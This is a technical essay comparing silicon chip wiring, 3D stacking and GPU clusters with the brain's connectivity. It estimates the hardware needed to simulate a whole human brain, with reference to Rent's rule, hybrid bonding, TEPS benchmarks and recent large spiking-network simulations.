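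The most advanced chips have up to 20 layers of metal wiring, according to Naik (2024) in *Beyond Backside Power*. The wires nearest the transistors are the thinnest and have the smallest pitch, which is the distance between the centres of adjacent wires. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking the 2nm barrier* gives a pitch of 36 nanometres for "5-nanometre" chips, compared with 440 to 500 nanometres in the late 1990s, when chips had about six layers. Higher layers have thicker, more widely spaced wires. Huawei's Tingbo He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, gives 720 nanometres as a typical pitch for the top layer.

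According to the equipment maker Applied Materials, a smartphone processor has over 16 billion transistors and over 32 billion vias and contacts, and the copper wiring in an advanced chip can total more than 60 miles. With tens of billions of transistors on the chip, that is only a few micrometres of wire per transistor, whereas the brain has about a centimetre of fibre per neuron.

Small groups of transistors form logic gates, which do simple operations such as checking whether two inputs are both on. The number of other gates that a gate's output goes to is called its fan-out, and it is usually small. *Network-driven design principles for neuromorphic systems* notes that fan-out is low for most connections in conventional digital systems but has to be taken into account in neural networks. Every input is a tiny capacitor that the sending gate has to charge, so a gate with more targets takes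 longer to switch.

Designers use a tree of amplifiers called buffers to send a signal to thousands of targets. If each buffer drives four inputs, six levels can reach 4⁶ = 4,096 inputs, about as many as a typical neuron has synapses. The tree takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 buffers. Chips distribute the clock signal this way because it has to go almost everywhere. One block of a Huawei phone chip had 43,600 clock buffers before a redesign cut the number to 19,000.

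### Why long wires are slow and use a lot of energy

A wire's resistance and its capacitance, the amount of charge it takes to change its voltage, are both proportional to its length. The signal delay is roughly proportional to their product, so doubling a wire's length roughly quadruples the delay. Designers avoid this by cutting long wires into segments with amplifiers between them. The delay then grows only in proportion to length, but the amplifiers take up space and use energy.

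Thinner wires carry signals more slowly. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre. If the gaps between wires shrink as well, the capacitance per millimetre stays about the same, so the signal takes about four times as long to travel a given distance. Naik adds that the lining of each wire's trench now leaves barely any room for the copper. Long routes therefore need the thick wires near the top of the chip, where far fewer wires fit.

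Sending a bit along a wire takes ½*CV*² of energy, where *C* is the wire's capacitance and *V* is the change in voltage. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy per bit therefore grows at least in proportion to distance, and amplifiers and other circuits on long links can make it grow faster. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 600 femtojoules for sending one bit across a chip, about four times the 150 it lists for an arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers. (A femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule.)

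### Rent's rule

In 1960 an IBM engineer, E. F. Rent, compared the number of components in pieces of a computer with the number of connections leading out of them. Landman and Russo published the relationship in 1971, and Lanzerotti, Fiorenza and Rand (2005), in *Microminiature packaging and integrated circuitry*, later printed Rent's original memoranda. The rule is

*T* = *t* · *g*ᵖ

*T* is the number of links that cross the boundary of a block of circuitry, and *g* is the number of gates inside it. The constant *t* is, in principle, the number of links of a single gate, since *T* = *t* when *g* = 1. The Rent exponent *p* is usually between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the number of external links grows as the block gets larger.

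For chips and the modules that hold them, Lanzerotti and colleagues list *t* = 1.4 and *p* = 0.63. A block of 1,000 gates then has 1.4 × 1,000⁰·⁶³, or about 109, external links, which is one for every 9 gates. A block of a million gates has about 8,400, or one for every 120 gates. They list an even lower exponent for static memory (*t* = 6, *p* = 0.12). With those values, a block of a million units needs about 30 links, because it only has to receive an address and return the data stored there.

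The exponent also determines how tightly designers have to pack the wires at the edge of a block. In a flat square block, the edge length is proportional to *g*⁰·⁵. If *p* is 0.63, the number of links grows faster than the edge, and a block with a thousand times as many gates needs about 2.5 times as many links per millimetre of edge. The surface of a cube grows as *g*⁰·⁶⁷, so in a three-dimensional block with the same exponent, the number of links would grow more slowly than the surface. Ozaktas (2004), in *Information flow and interconnections in computing*, attributes Rent's rule itself to fitting a network with a complex, high-dimensional pattern of links into two or three dimensions.

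In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) tested whether brains obey the same rule. They compared a small benchmark circuit with a roundworm's nervous system and two maps of the human brain. One map used brain scans of 259 people to find regions whose volumes vary together, and the other traced fibre bundles in five people.

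The team estimated each exponent in two ways. First they repeatedly split the network in half, cutting as few links as possible and ignoring where the units were. Then they placed 5,000 boxes of random sizes over the physical layout and counted the units inside each box and the links that crossed its sides.

| Network | Units | Exponent from splitting the network | Exponent from the physical layout |
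|---|---|---|---|
| Computer circuit | 440 gates | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Roundworm | 277 neurons | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Human brain, regional volumes | 104 regions | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Human brain, fibre bundles | 1,000 regions | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The exponents from splitting are the same within the margins of error, so by this measure the circuit and the brains have similarly complex wiring. The brains' layouts have physical exponents close to the lowest that such networks allow. The circuit's layout is less efficient, but the researchers had to place its gates themselves, using software. When they rewired the networks to minimise the length of the links, the splitting exponents fell to between 0.43 and 0.59, so the wiring could be made shorter only by making the network simpler.

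A circuit of 440 gates is tiny, and the human brain maps show connections between regions rather than cells. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* applied Rent's rule to a map of a fruit fly's brain that is much more detailed than the human ones. *The fractal brain* reports that the fly brain's exponent is typical of a system packed as tightly as possible, but that it is still unclear whether the rule holds in the mammalian neocortex.

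Even if the exponents match, the number of links can differ greatly. With *p* = 0.75, a block of a million gates with three links each would have about 95,000 external links, while a block of a million neurons with 7,000 incoming synapses each would have about 220 million. Far fewer fibres would enter the block of neurons, though, because many synapses share an axon.

### How engineers stack chips

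The largest single piece of silicon, or die, that manufacturers can normally make is a little over 800 square millimetres, according to PC Gamer's *TSMC makes the world's graphics chips*. Bigger processors need several dies, either side by side or in a stack. The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025) reports that side-by-side packaging has 25 connections per square millimetre, while stacking has 10,000 and uses less than 1% as much energy to move each bit.

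The older way to stack dies is to join them with microbumps, small balls of solder that melt between matching metal pads. Microbumps were traditionally about 40 micrometres apart, and the latest memory chips have reduced that to about 10, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). If the balls are any closer, the solder can spread and touch its neighbours.

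A die has its transistors and wiring on one face, and the other face is bare silicon. Engineers can join two dies face to face, but in a taller stack some signals have to pass through the silicon in copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias, which are large and take up space that transistors could use. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* reports about 1,500 signals per square millimetre for a real design with the face of one die against the back of another, and about 14,000 for two dies face to face.

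The face-to-face figure depends on hybrid bonding, which needs no solder. Manufacturers polish both surfaces until they vary in height by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, leaving the copper pads a few nanometres below the insulator around them. Pressing the surfaces together makes the insulators stick. Heating the stack to 200 to 300 °C then expands the copper until the facing pads meet and fuse.

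TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, offers hybrid bonding at a pitch of 6 micrometres, down from 9 in 2023, and plans to reach 4.5 by 2029. On a square grid, a pitch of 6 micrometres gives (1,000 / 6)², or about 28,000 pads per square millimetre. The 14,000 signals are about half that number, but stacks also need pads for power.

Huawei is well ahead of this in one product. It can't buy the machines that print the smallest transistors, so it has concentrated on stacking instead. On October 1, 2026, it launched a phone with a stacked processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). The processor's pads are 1.5 micrometres apart. It has 50 million vertical links, but only 10 to 15% of them carry signals, according to He's paper. That is roughly 44,000 to 67,000 signal-carrying links per square millimetre.

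The paper describes splitting the chip's main computing blocks across both layers to shorten their wires. But Downing (2026) reports in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that a teardown found mostly cache (fast memory) and input-output circuits on the lower die. So fairly little of the computing logic may be split across the two layers.

Research laboratories have made much denser connections. In May 2026 the Belgian research centre imec (2026) and the equipment maker EV Group announced hybrid bonding at a pitch of 200 nanometres. A square grid at that pitch would have 25 million pads per square millimetre, and the hexagonal grid they used has slightly more. They made test wafers with chains of pads and four layers of wiring on each side, not working processors.

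In monolithic 3D, manufacturers build a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first layer's wiring instead of bonding layers together, so the links between the layers can be as small as ordinary vias. But making good silicon transistors usually takes temperatures that would damage the wiring underneath, so researchers are trying materials that they can process below about 400 °C, such as carbon nanotubes. In *N3XT 3D MOSAIC*, Stanford's Subhasish Mitra gives about 100 million vertical links per square millimetre for monolithic 3D, compared with 3,000 for through-silicon vias.

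### How silicon compares with the brain

The table compares pads on a square grid with the axons that cross a cut through brain tissue.

| | Pitch or typical spacing (micrometres) | Links per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Microbumps, traditional | 40 | 625 |
| Microbumps, latest memory | 10 | 10,000 |
| TSMC hybrid bonding, 2026 | 6 | 28,000 |
| TSMC hybrid bonding, planned for 2029 | 4.5 | 49,000 |
| Huawei phone processor, 2026 | 1.5 | 440,000 |
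| imec and EV Group test wafers, 2026 | 0.2 | 25 million |
| Monolithic 3D | about 0.1 | 100 million |
| Human white matter | 1.6 to 3.2 | 100,000 to 400,000 |
| Mouse grey matter | 0.7 | 2 million |

Huawei's processor already has as many pads per square millimetre as white matter has fibres. Its signal-carrying pads alone are less dense than white matter fibres, and about 1/45 to 1/30 as dense as the axons in mouse grey matter. TSMC's 14,000 signals per square millimetre are about 1/140 as dense as those axons. The imec and EV Group test wafers have more than twelve times as many pads per square millimetre as mouse grey matter has axons. If only 10 to 15% of those pads carried signals, as in Huawei's chip, their signal density would still be about equal to the axon density of mouse grey matter.

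Within a single thin layer, silicon has long had denser wiring than the brain. According to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*, two of the lower metal layers in Intel's "Intel 4" process have a pitch of 45 nanometres. That fits about 22,000 wires into each millimetre of width. A slice of mouse cortex one micrometre thick has only about 2,000 axons crossing each millimetre.

But a chip has few such layers. With 20 metal layers, about ten run in any one direction, so even if all of them had a 45-nanometre pitch, only 220,000 wires would cross each millimetre. Human cortex is about 2.5 millimetres thick, so at the mouse density, 5 million axons would cross each millimetre of its width, more than twenty times the number of wires. Even the lowest human estimate, 0.3 million per square millimetre, gives three times as many axons as wires.

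The tallest stacks today are memory chips. A stack of 16 memory dies can be up to 775 micrometres high, and with microbumps 10 micrometres apart it has about 200,000 vertical links per cubic millimetre. Human cortex has between 150 and 660 million synapses in the same volume, at least 700 times as many. The same stack with pads 200 nanometres apart would have about 500 million links per cubic millimetre, which is within the range for human cortex, but nobody has stacked more than two layers at that spacing.

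Counting only vertical links leaves out most of a chip's connections. The input of a logic gate is a closer counterpart to a synapse, and ordinary logic uses about two transistors per input. Huawei's processor has 238 million transistors per square millimetre across its two layers, or roughly 120 million inputs. The cortex under a square millimetre of the brain's surface has about 400 million to 1.6 billion synapses, only 3 to 14 times as many. Because the chip's two layers are very thin, its inputs are much denser than synapses within the volume they fill.

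This count favors silicon, because a synapse has a strength that changes with experience, while storing a single 8-bit weight in a chip's fast memory takes 48 transistors. Nearly all of a chip's gate inputs also come from nearby gates, and each gate sends its output to only a few others.

Links between distant layers are especially hard to build. In a stack of 16 layers where each square millimetre of every layer sends 10,000 links to other layers chosen at random, about 85,000 links would have to cross each square millimetre at the middle of the stack. That is three times the number of pads that fit in that area at a pitch of 6 micrometres. Each link would also need a hole through every layer it passed, whereas an axon can grow between the cells in its way.

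### Heat, yield and alignment

The brain produces about 20 watts of heat in a volume of more than a litre, and blood carries that heat away from all parts of it. A large GPU produces hundreds of watts in about 800 square millimetres of silicon, and the heat escapes mainly through one face of the chip.

Stacking makes this worse faster than one might expect. Suppose every layer gives off the same amount of heat and all of it leaves through the top. In a stack of *n* layers, the heat from all *n* has to cross the top boundary, the heat from *n* − 1 has to cross the next one down, and so on. The temperature rises at each boundary in proportion to the heat crossing it, so the bottom layer is hotter than the outside by an amount proportional to

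1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

Two layers give 3 and eight layers give 36, so four times as many layers make the temperature rise twelve times as large.

In Mitra's example of a chip with four layers of AI processors, 88% of the temperature rise is inside the stack, where a better heat sink on top can't remove it. Designers can add metal columns to carry heat upwards, but existing methods would increase the chip's area by 5% with 3 layers and by 78% with 12. Mitra's group proposes replacing some of the insulator between the wires with a film of diamond, which conducts heat about 500 times as well. In a test structure with small heaters, diamond and metal columns together reduced the temperature rise about tenfold.

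Huawei's He argues that engineers worry too much about heat, because wires use more energy than gates and stacking shortens the wires. At the same performance, the AI unit in the stacked Kirin chip used 66% less power than the one in its unstacked predecessor, and the graphics unit used 58% less. But much of the saving came from running more circuits at a lower voltage. The new AI unit has four large cores, while the old one had one large core and two small ones. At full speed, the main blocks gave off more heat per square millimetre than before. Huawei's own measurements show that two layers can work in a phone, but a data-centre chip with many layers of active logic is a much harder case.

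Yield, the share of finished chips that work, also limits the height of a stack. Manufacturers can bond whole wafers and cut them up afterwards, but then they can't avoid joining good dies to bad ones. If 90% of dies work, 81% of two-layer stacks will have no bad die, but only about 19% (0.9¹⁶) of 16-layer stacks will. Bonding can also fail, because a particle less than a micrometre across can hold the surfaces apart and break the connection at many pads.

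The alternative is to test each die first and place only the good ones. Testing costs money, and placement is slow, at up to about 2,000 dies an hour. It is also less precise. The finest pitch anyone showed for single dies at a major packaging conference in 2026 was 1 micrometre, five times the record for whole wafers.

Van Gerven (2026) explains in *Imec and EVG push hybrid bonding to 200 nanometers* that alignment generally has to be accurate to about a quarter of the pitch. A 200-nanometre pitch therefore allows an error of about 50 nanometres anywhere on a 300-millimetre wafer. The imec and EV Group wafers had errors below 40 nanometres.

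Most chip companies don't yet use the finest pitch they can get. Fujitsu's Monaka, a data-centre processor due in 2027, uses a 9-micrometre pitch, although TSMC offers 6 micrometres. Intel's newest server processor also uses 9 micrometres. Monaka's designers put processor cores only on top of memory, partly because of heat. Memory makers, which many people expected to be the largest users of hybrid bonding, have put it off until later in the decade.

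### What optical links can add

Unlike a long wire, a long optical link needs little more energy than a short one, because most of the energy goes into turning the electrical signal into light and back. One fibre can also carry many signals at once in different colours. *Driving Down Link Energy and Driving Up Link Density in GPU Networks*, from NVIDIA's research group, concludes that GPU systems will need dense optical transmitters and receivers beside the processor to keep growing. These would let more data move between chips and make distant chips easier to reach.

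Using light instead of wires would do little to increase the number of physical links. A standard glass fibre is about an eighth of a millimetre thick, so only eight fit along each millimetre of a chip's edge, compared with 22,000 wires in one metal layer. Light can also travel through waveguides, narrow channels on the chip itself, but these usually have to be a micrometre or two apart to stop light leaking between them. That is close to the spacing of nerve fibres in white matter and far wider than the spacing of a chip's finest wires.

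Light may be more useful for fan-out, because a waveguide can split a signal among many receivers. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) describes a brain-like network designed on this principle. Each artificial neuron receives on average about 17 links from its immediate neighbourhood and about 18 from the wider region. The network has a Rent exponent of 0.99, so its external links grow almost as fast as the number of neurons. Its superconducting parts work only at very low temperatures.

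## Can a few fast, shared wires replace many slow ones?

Chips have far fewer long links than the brain, but each one is much faster. An average neuron sends about one signal a second down its axon, while a wire on a chip can change its voltage a billion times a second. Engineers can therefore let millions of artificial neurons take turns on one wire, which is called multiplexing. This saves wires but requires memory, because the machine must store where each neuron's signals go.

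### How a spike travels as a number

Each message on a shared wire has to identify its sender, whereas everything on a private wire comes from the same one. Designers of brain-like hardware usually give every neuron a number and send that number along the wire when the neuron fires, in a message called an address event. The message needs no time stamp if it arrives almost at once, because its arrival time is close enough to the time of the spike.

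The receiving processor looks the number up in a table. If neuron 5 fires, row 5 might list neurons 12, 40 and 77, with connection strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3. The processor adds those strengths to the three neurons' running totals. Any neuron whose total passes its threshold then fires, and the processor sends its number out on the wire.

The wire carries one message per spike, however many targets the neuron has. Fan-out happens in memory, where a neuron with 3,000 synapses has a row of 3,000 entries.

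Sharing a fast wire works well for sparse, scattered activity but badly for large synchronised bursts. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion and 2³⁷ about 137 billion. A wire that carries a billion bits a second can send such a number in 37 nanoseconds, or 27 million of them a second. If 10 million neurons share the wire and each fires once a second at random, the wire is busy 37% of the time and the average message waits about 11 nanoseconds, far less than the milliseconds that signals take in the brain. But if a million of those neurons fire in the same millisecond, the last message waits 37 milliseconds.

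A standard 400-gigabit-a-second data-centre link could carry all the spikes that cross the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres connecting the two halves of the human brain. At 0.1 to 2 spikes a second each, the fibres carry 20 to 500 million spikes a second in total. At 37 bits per spike, that is at most 18.5 gigabits a second, so the link has more than 20 times the capacity needed. Sending every spike in the brain once would take 40 to 800 gigabytes a second, and one Rubin GPU's links can carry 3,600 gigabytes a second.

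In a real machine, each spike has to reach every chip that holds some of the neuron's targets. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, describe how their software does this. Each GPU holds a share of the neurons, plus a list of "image" neurons that stand in for neurons on other GPUs that have targets on this one. When a neuron fires, its GPU looks up which other GPUs have an image of it and sends each one the image's position in that GPU's list. The receiving GPU finds the image and delivers the spike as if it had come from a local neuron.

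### Why large networks on chips share wires

Bailey and Hammerstrom (1988) argued in *Why VLSI Implementations of Associative VLCNs Require Connection Multiplexing* that big neural networks on silicon have to share wires, because the area needed for private wires grows with the cube of the number of connections per unit.

Simple geometry leads to the same cube. Place units on a square grid with a spacing of *s*, and give each one private wires to its *k* nearest neighbours. Those neighbours fill a square √*k* units across, so a wire that runs only along rows and columns has an average length of ½√*k* × *s*. Each unit then needs ½*k*¹·⁵ × *s* of wire in total. If wires have a pitch of *w* and the chip has *L* layers of metal, the wire has to fit into an area of *L* × *s*². This gives

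*s* = *wk*¹·⁵ / 2*L*, so the area per unit is *s*² = *w*²*k*³ / 4*L*²

With 3,000 connections per unit and 20 layers, all with a 45-nanometre pitch (better than any real chip), the units would have to be 185 micrometres apart. The largest ordinary die would hold about 23,000 of them. Doubling the number of connections would cut that number to about 3,000.

The area per unit grows with the cube of *k* only if every connection has its own wire. An axon branches instead, and a chip could copy that by giving each unit one wire that connects to all *k* neighbours in turn. That wire would be only about *k* × *s* long, so the area per unit would grow with the square of *k*. By the same arithmetic, the wires for nearly 18 million units would fit on the die. But storing 3,000 8-bit weights at 48 transistors each takes 144,000 transistors per unit, so an H100's 80 billion transistors would be enough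 for only about 550,000 units.

So saving space on wires is a weaker argument for sharing them than it was in 1988, at least for local connections. Flexibility is now a better argument, because a chip's wires can't change after it is made, whereas a table in memory can describe any network and can change while the machine runs. Memory chips also store a bit in much less space than a processor's fast memory does.

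### How much memory a whole brain needs

Suppose each synapse takes up 4 bytes, with 24 bits to identify its target among up to 16 million neurons on a GPU and 8 bits for its strength. The brain's 180 to 320 trillion synapses would then need 0.7 to 1.3 petabytes. That would fill the memory of 9,000 to 16,000 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or 2,500 to 4,400 Rubin GPUs with 288 gigabytes each. The wider range of 100 to 750 trillion synapses would require 5,000 to about 37,000 H100s.

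Existing software is much less compact. In their largest runs, Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU, so each synapse had about 25 bytes available. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) needed at least 4,608 nodes (the separate computers in a supercomputer) to simulate 100 trillion synapses. Those nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory in total, or about 27 bytes per synapse. At 25 bytes per synapse, simulating a human brain would take between 56,000 and 100,000 H100s. Very few neuroscientists have that many, although the companies with the largest AI clusters do.

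Much of the extra memory goes on delays, buffers and the index that tells a GPU where each sender's row begins. Random wiring makes this index very large. A neuron with a few thousand targets scattered over 9,000 to 16,000 GPUs has at least one target on about 21% of them, so each GPU would need index entries for about 18 billion neurons. At 5 bytes per entry, the index alone would take 90 gigabytes, which is more memory than the GPU has. Real brains are easier to store because most connections are local, so a GPU that simulates one patch of tissue needs entries for far fewer neurons.

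Memory capacity has also grown much more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, as it stood in 2004, with El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. Its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory could still hold several copies of the 4-byte table.

### Which resource runs out first

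When a spike arrives, the GPU reads 4 bytes from the table for each synapse, then reads and rewrites a 4-byte running total for the target neuron. That makes 12 bytes per signal. With 18 to 640 trillion signals a second, simulating the whole brain needs 0.2 to 7.7 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The 9,000 to 16,000 H100s that hold the table provide 27 to 48 petabytes a second.

This margin exists only if the machine doesn't update idle synapses. An H100 needs 27 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, whereas brain simulations typically use time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A program that updated every synapse at every step would run about 270 times slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when a spike arrives cuts the computing needed for a brain emulation by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in densely connected networks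 with high overall firing rates, because the machine then has to handle many events at once.

The load on the links between GPUs is harder to assess, because it depends on how many GPUs each spike has to reach. In H100 clusters, each GPU usually has a link to the machines outside its group of eight that carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second in each direction. The table below rounds each 37-bit message up to 5 bytes.

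| Resource | Needed in real time | Available | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity, all GPUs | 0.7 to 1.3 petabytes | 0.7 to 1.3 petabytes | all |
| Memory bandwidth, all GPUs | 0.2 to 7.7 petabytes/s | 27 to 48 petabytes/s | 1 to 16% |
| Link of one GPU, if every spike goes to every GPU | 43 to 860 gigabytes/s | 50 gigabytes/s | 86 to 1,700% |
| Link of one GPU, if wiring is random and spikes go only where needed | 9 to 180 gigabytes/s | 50 gigabytes/s | 18 to 360% |
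| Link of one GPU, if each spike goes to 100 GPUs | 0.5 to 5 gigabytes/s | 50 gigabytes/s | 1 to 11% |

Memory capacity is the first limit, because it determines how many GPUs the model needs. Enough GPUs to hold the synapses will also have more than enough bandwidth, provided that neurons with many mutual connections are on the same GPU. If neurons are poorly placed and fire at high rates, the links between GPUs saturate well before the memory bandwidth does.

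Feng and colleagues measured how widely traffic spreads in a model whose long-range wiring follows brain scans. They divided the model among about 295,000 processes (separately running copies of the program). Each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, or 6% of the total, and the most widely connected one sent spikes to almost 92,000.

### Traversed edges per second

A supercomputer benchmark that measures traversed edges per second (TEPS) offers a rough check on these calculations. It uses a large random graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). The computer starts at one vertex, finds all its neighbours, then all their unvisited neighbours, and continues until it has reached every vertex it can. Its score is the number of edges in the part of the graph it covered, divided by the time taken. The published score is a harmonic mean over 64 trials (RIKEN, *Fugaku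 Tops Graph500 Ranking*, 2025).

The task involves almost no arithmetic. The processors spend nearly all their time fetching scattered entries from memory and sending each other short messages, much as they do in a brain simulation.

In 2015 AI Impacts proposed measuring the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), counting each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one traversed edge. By that count, the brain runs at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. Sequoia, then the fastest computer on the TEPS benchmark, reached 23 trillion, near the bottom of that range.

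The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons and treats the average firing rate of neurons as the average rate at synapses, which would be wrong if neurons that fire often have unusually many or few synapses. It also assumes that a spike conveys about as much information as one step along an edge. One of its authors expected this assumption to be off by less than a factor of two, because doubling the precision of a spike's timing adds only one bit.

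Vertices in the benchmark also have far fewer links than neurons do, averaging 32 rather than thousands. AI Impacts expects this to make little difference, since the work depends mainly on the total number of edges. It also thinks the brain's local wiring should be easier to follow than a random graph.

In November 2025 NVIDIA raised the record to 410 trillion TEPS, using 8,192 H100s in a commercial data centre in Dallas. That rate is towards the upper end of the range for the brain, and above the 180 to 320 trillion that an average of one spike a second would give.

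The graph had 2.2 trillion vertices and 35 trillion edges, but the human brain has about five to nine times as many connections. The previous record-holder, Japan's Fugaku, processed a graph much closer to the brain in number of connections. Graph500, which ranks computers on this benchmark, lists a run in which Fugaku used 152,064 nodes to process a graph with 2⁴³ vertices. At the standard 16 edges per vertex, that graph had about 141 trillion edges, nearly four-fifths of the low estimate for the brain. Fugaku traversed its edges at a rate of 204 trillion per second.

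NVIDIA's run averaged 50 billion edges a second per H100. At that rate, the 9,000 GPUs needed for the low synapse count would reach 450 trillion TEPS, and the 16,000 needed for the high count would reach 800 trillion. Both exceed the brain's needs, which agrees with the finding that memory capacity is the tighter limit. Holding a graph with as many edges as the brain has synapses would take 42,000 to 74,000 H100s, at the number of edges per GPU in NVIDIA's run.

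One reason to think the benchmark overstates computers' performance relative to brains is that many of the fastest programs skip most of the edges, yet the score counts them all. Once these programs have reached most vertices, they check the neighbours of each remaining vertex and stop at the first one that has already been visited. A brain simulation can't skip connections this way, because it has to deliver every spike to every target.

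The other reason is timing. At 410 trillion TEPS, a search of 35 trillion edges takes less than a tenth of a second and needs only a few rounds of communication, each with a huge number of messages. A brain simulation running in real time may need thousands of much smaller rounds every second.

### The largest simulations so far

No published simulation has combined the brain's full number of synapses with real-time speed.

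| Simulation | Year | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (Fudan University) | 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 2025 | 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion |
| Golosio and colleagues, random network | 2025 | 1,024 GPUs | 230 million | 2.59 trillion |
| CerebroSim | 2026 | 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion |

The mouse simulation has few neurons because it models each one in biophysical detail. The other three treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, which takes far less computing.

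CerebroSim, from September 2026, is the largest of them. Feng and colleagues ran it on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using 11.2 million processor cores. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small volumes and used scans to decide how many neurons each should contain and how likely any two volumes were to be connected. The individual connections, and their strengths and delays, are random, so the model matches a brain's statistics at the scale of a scan but doesn't copy anyone's wiring. Its 100 trillion synapses never change, and they amount to between a third and a little over half of the central estimate.

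The machine reached 24.4 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, about 1% of its processors' peak rate, so arithmetic speed clearly did not limit its performance.

Speed is the weak point of all these simulations. The Digital Brain ran 120 times slower than real time. Golosio and colleagues also simulated a much smaller model of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, which ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. Feng and colleagues report how CerebroSim's speed scales with the number of nodes, but they don't compare it with real time.

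It is also doubtful that these simulations store every synapse separately in memory. According to Golosio and colleagues, the Digital Brain, which has 48 trillion connections, doesn't store information on individual synapses. CerebroSim can regenerate synapses when it needs them. Each time a given neuron fires, a random-number generator starts from the same seed and produces the same targets and strengths, so the program doesn't have to keep them in between. Together with a more compact index, this method cut memory use to 22% in a test on 144 nodes. Feng and colleagues don't make clear whether the full run used this method.

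Golosio and colleagues did store every synapse, but at a much smaller scale. Their largest complete run used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, whose operators don't allow larger jobs. To estimate what a bigger machine could do, they had four GPUs build their share of a larger network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This measures memory use and construction time, but the GPUs exchange no spikes, so it can't show how fast the network would run.

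On that basis, they project that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses. They also expect the more powerful German machine JUPITER to reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. CerebroSim has since matched that synapse count on a different machine, but the JUPITER figures remain a projection.

### Waiting for messages

These models are hard to run faster mainly because spikes make very small messages. In CerebroSim, the average message is 357 bytes long, while a network link typically needs packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to reach full speed. Sent one by one, such messages would use only about 4% of a link's bandwidth. At that rate, the 50 gigabytes a second in the earlier calculation would fall to about 2, which is less than some of the better-placed models need.

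Feng and colleagues get around this by bundling messages. Each process combines all messages going in roughly the same direction and sends them to an intermediate process, which unpacks the bundle, keeps what it needs and forwards the rest in new bundles. This adds stops, but most messages have time for them because real axons are slow too. In their model, a message is due on average 76 time steps after the spike, so the program can send urgent spikes first and use idle moments to send others early. The whole simulation ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software.

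Spreading a simulation over more nodes leaves each node less computing to do while messages are in transit. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, scaling from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes was 93% efficient. At 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71% because each node finished computing before its messages arrived. One hop on LineShine's network takes about a microsecond, so a message could in principle make some 90 hops in a real-time step of 0.1 milliseconds. Delay therefore doesn't rule out real-time simulation, but it limits how much adding more chips can help.

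### A claim of formal barriers

In *The Dimensionality Gap*, Mishra (2026) argues that GPUs face three formal barriers to emulating a brain, in communication, memory bandwidth and energy. The preprint is a useful statement of the case against shared wires, but its numbers support a weaker conclusion than Mishra draws.

The argument about communication compares a flat chip with a solid block. With *N* units, the number of signals that can cross the middle grows as *N*¹ᐟ² on the chip and as *N*²ᐟ³ in the block, so the chip falls behind by a factor of *N*¹ᐟ⁶. For 86 billion neurons, Mishra gives this factor as about 660, but it is about 66. Mishra then multiplies 660 by a fan-out of 7,000 to get 4.6 million extra data movements per neuron in each time step. This counts a separate message for every synapse, but an address event needs only one for each chip that holds targets. A cluster's cables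 also run in three dimensions, unlike the wiring of a flat chip, and LineShine's network is a fat tree, which has more capacity towards the top so that distant nodes can also communicate quickly.

Mishra calculates that a brain whose neurons fire once a second needs 4.8 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about 1,400 times what a single H100 has. That comparison is correct, but a single H100 can't store the synapses either. The thousands of GPUs that could store them together have several times the required bandwidth.

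Mishra's point about irregular access is stronger, because a neuron's targets are scattered across memory and GPUs reach only 1 to 10% of their peak bandwidth on scattered data. At 10%, the 16,000 H100s in the earlier calculation would have 4.8 petabytes a second of usable bandwidth, and the most active brain in the range would run at about 60% of natural speed. At 1%, it would run at 6%. A brain at the low end of the range would still run in real time, so the answer depends heavily on the brain's average firing rate.

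Programmers can recover some of the lost bandwidth. Feng and colleagues store all the synapses of one sending neuron next to each other, so the processor can read them in one pass and fetch the next entry while it handles the current one. Fetching further ahead made the program slower because few synapses are active at any moment, so most of the extra data was useless.

Mishra estimates that a brain-scale emulation could draw up to 6 megawatts, about 300,000 times the brain's 20 watts. At about 700 watts each, 9,000 to 16,000 H100s would use 6 to 11 megawatts, so the estimate is reasonable for a machine with compact tables. Six megawatts is about 1% of the power of the largest AI data centre.

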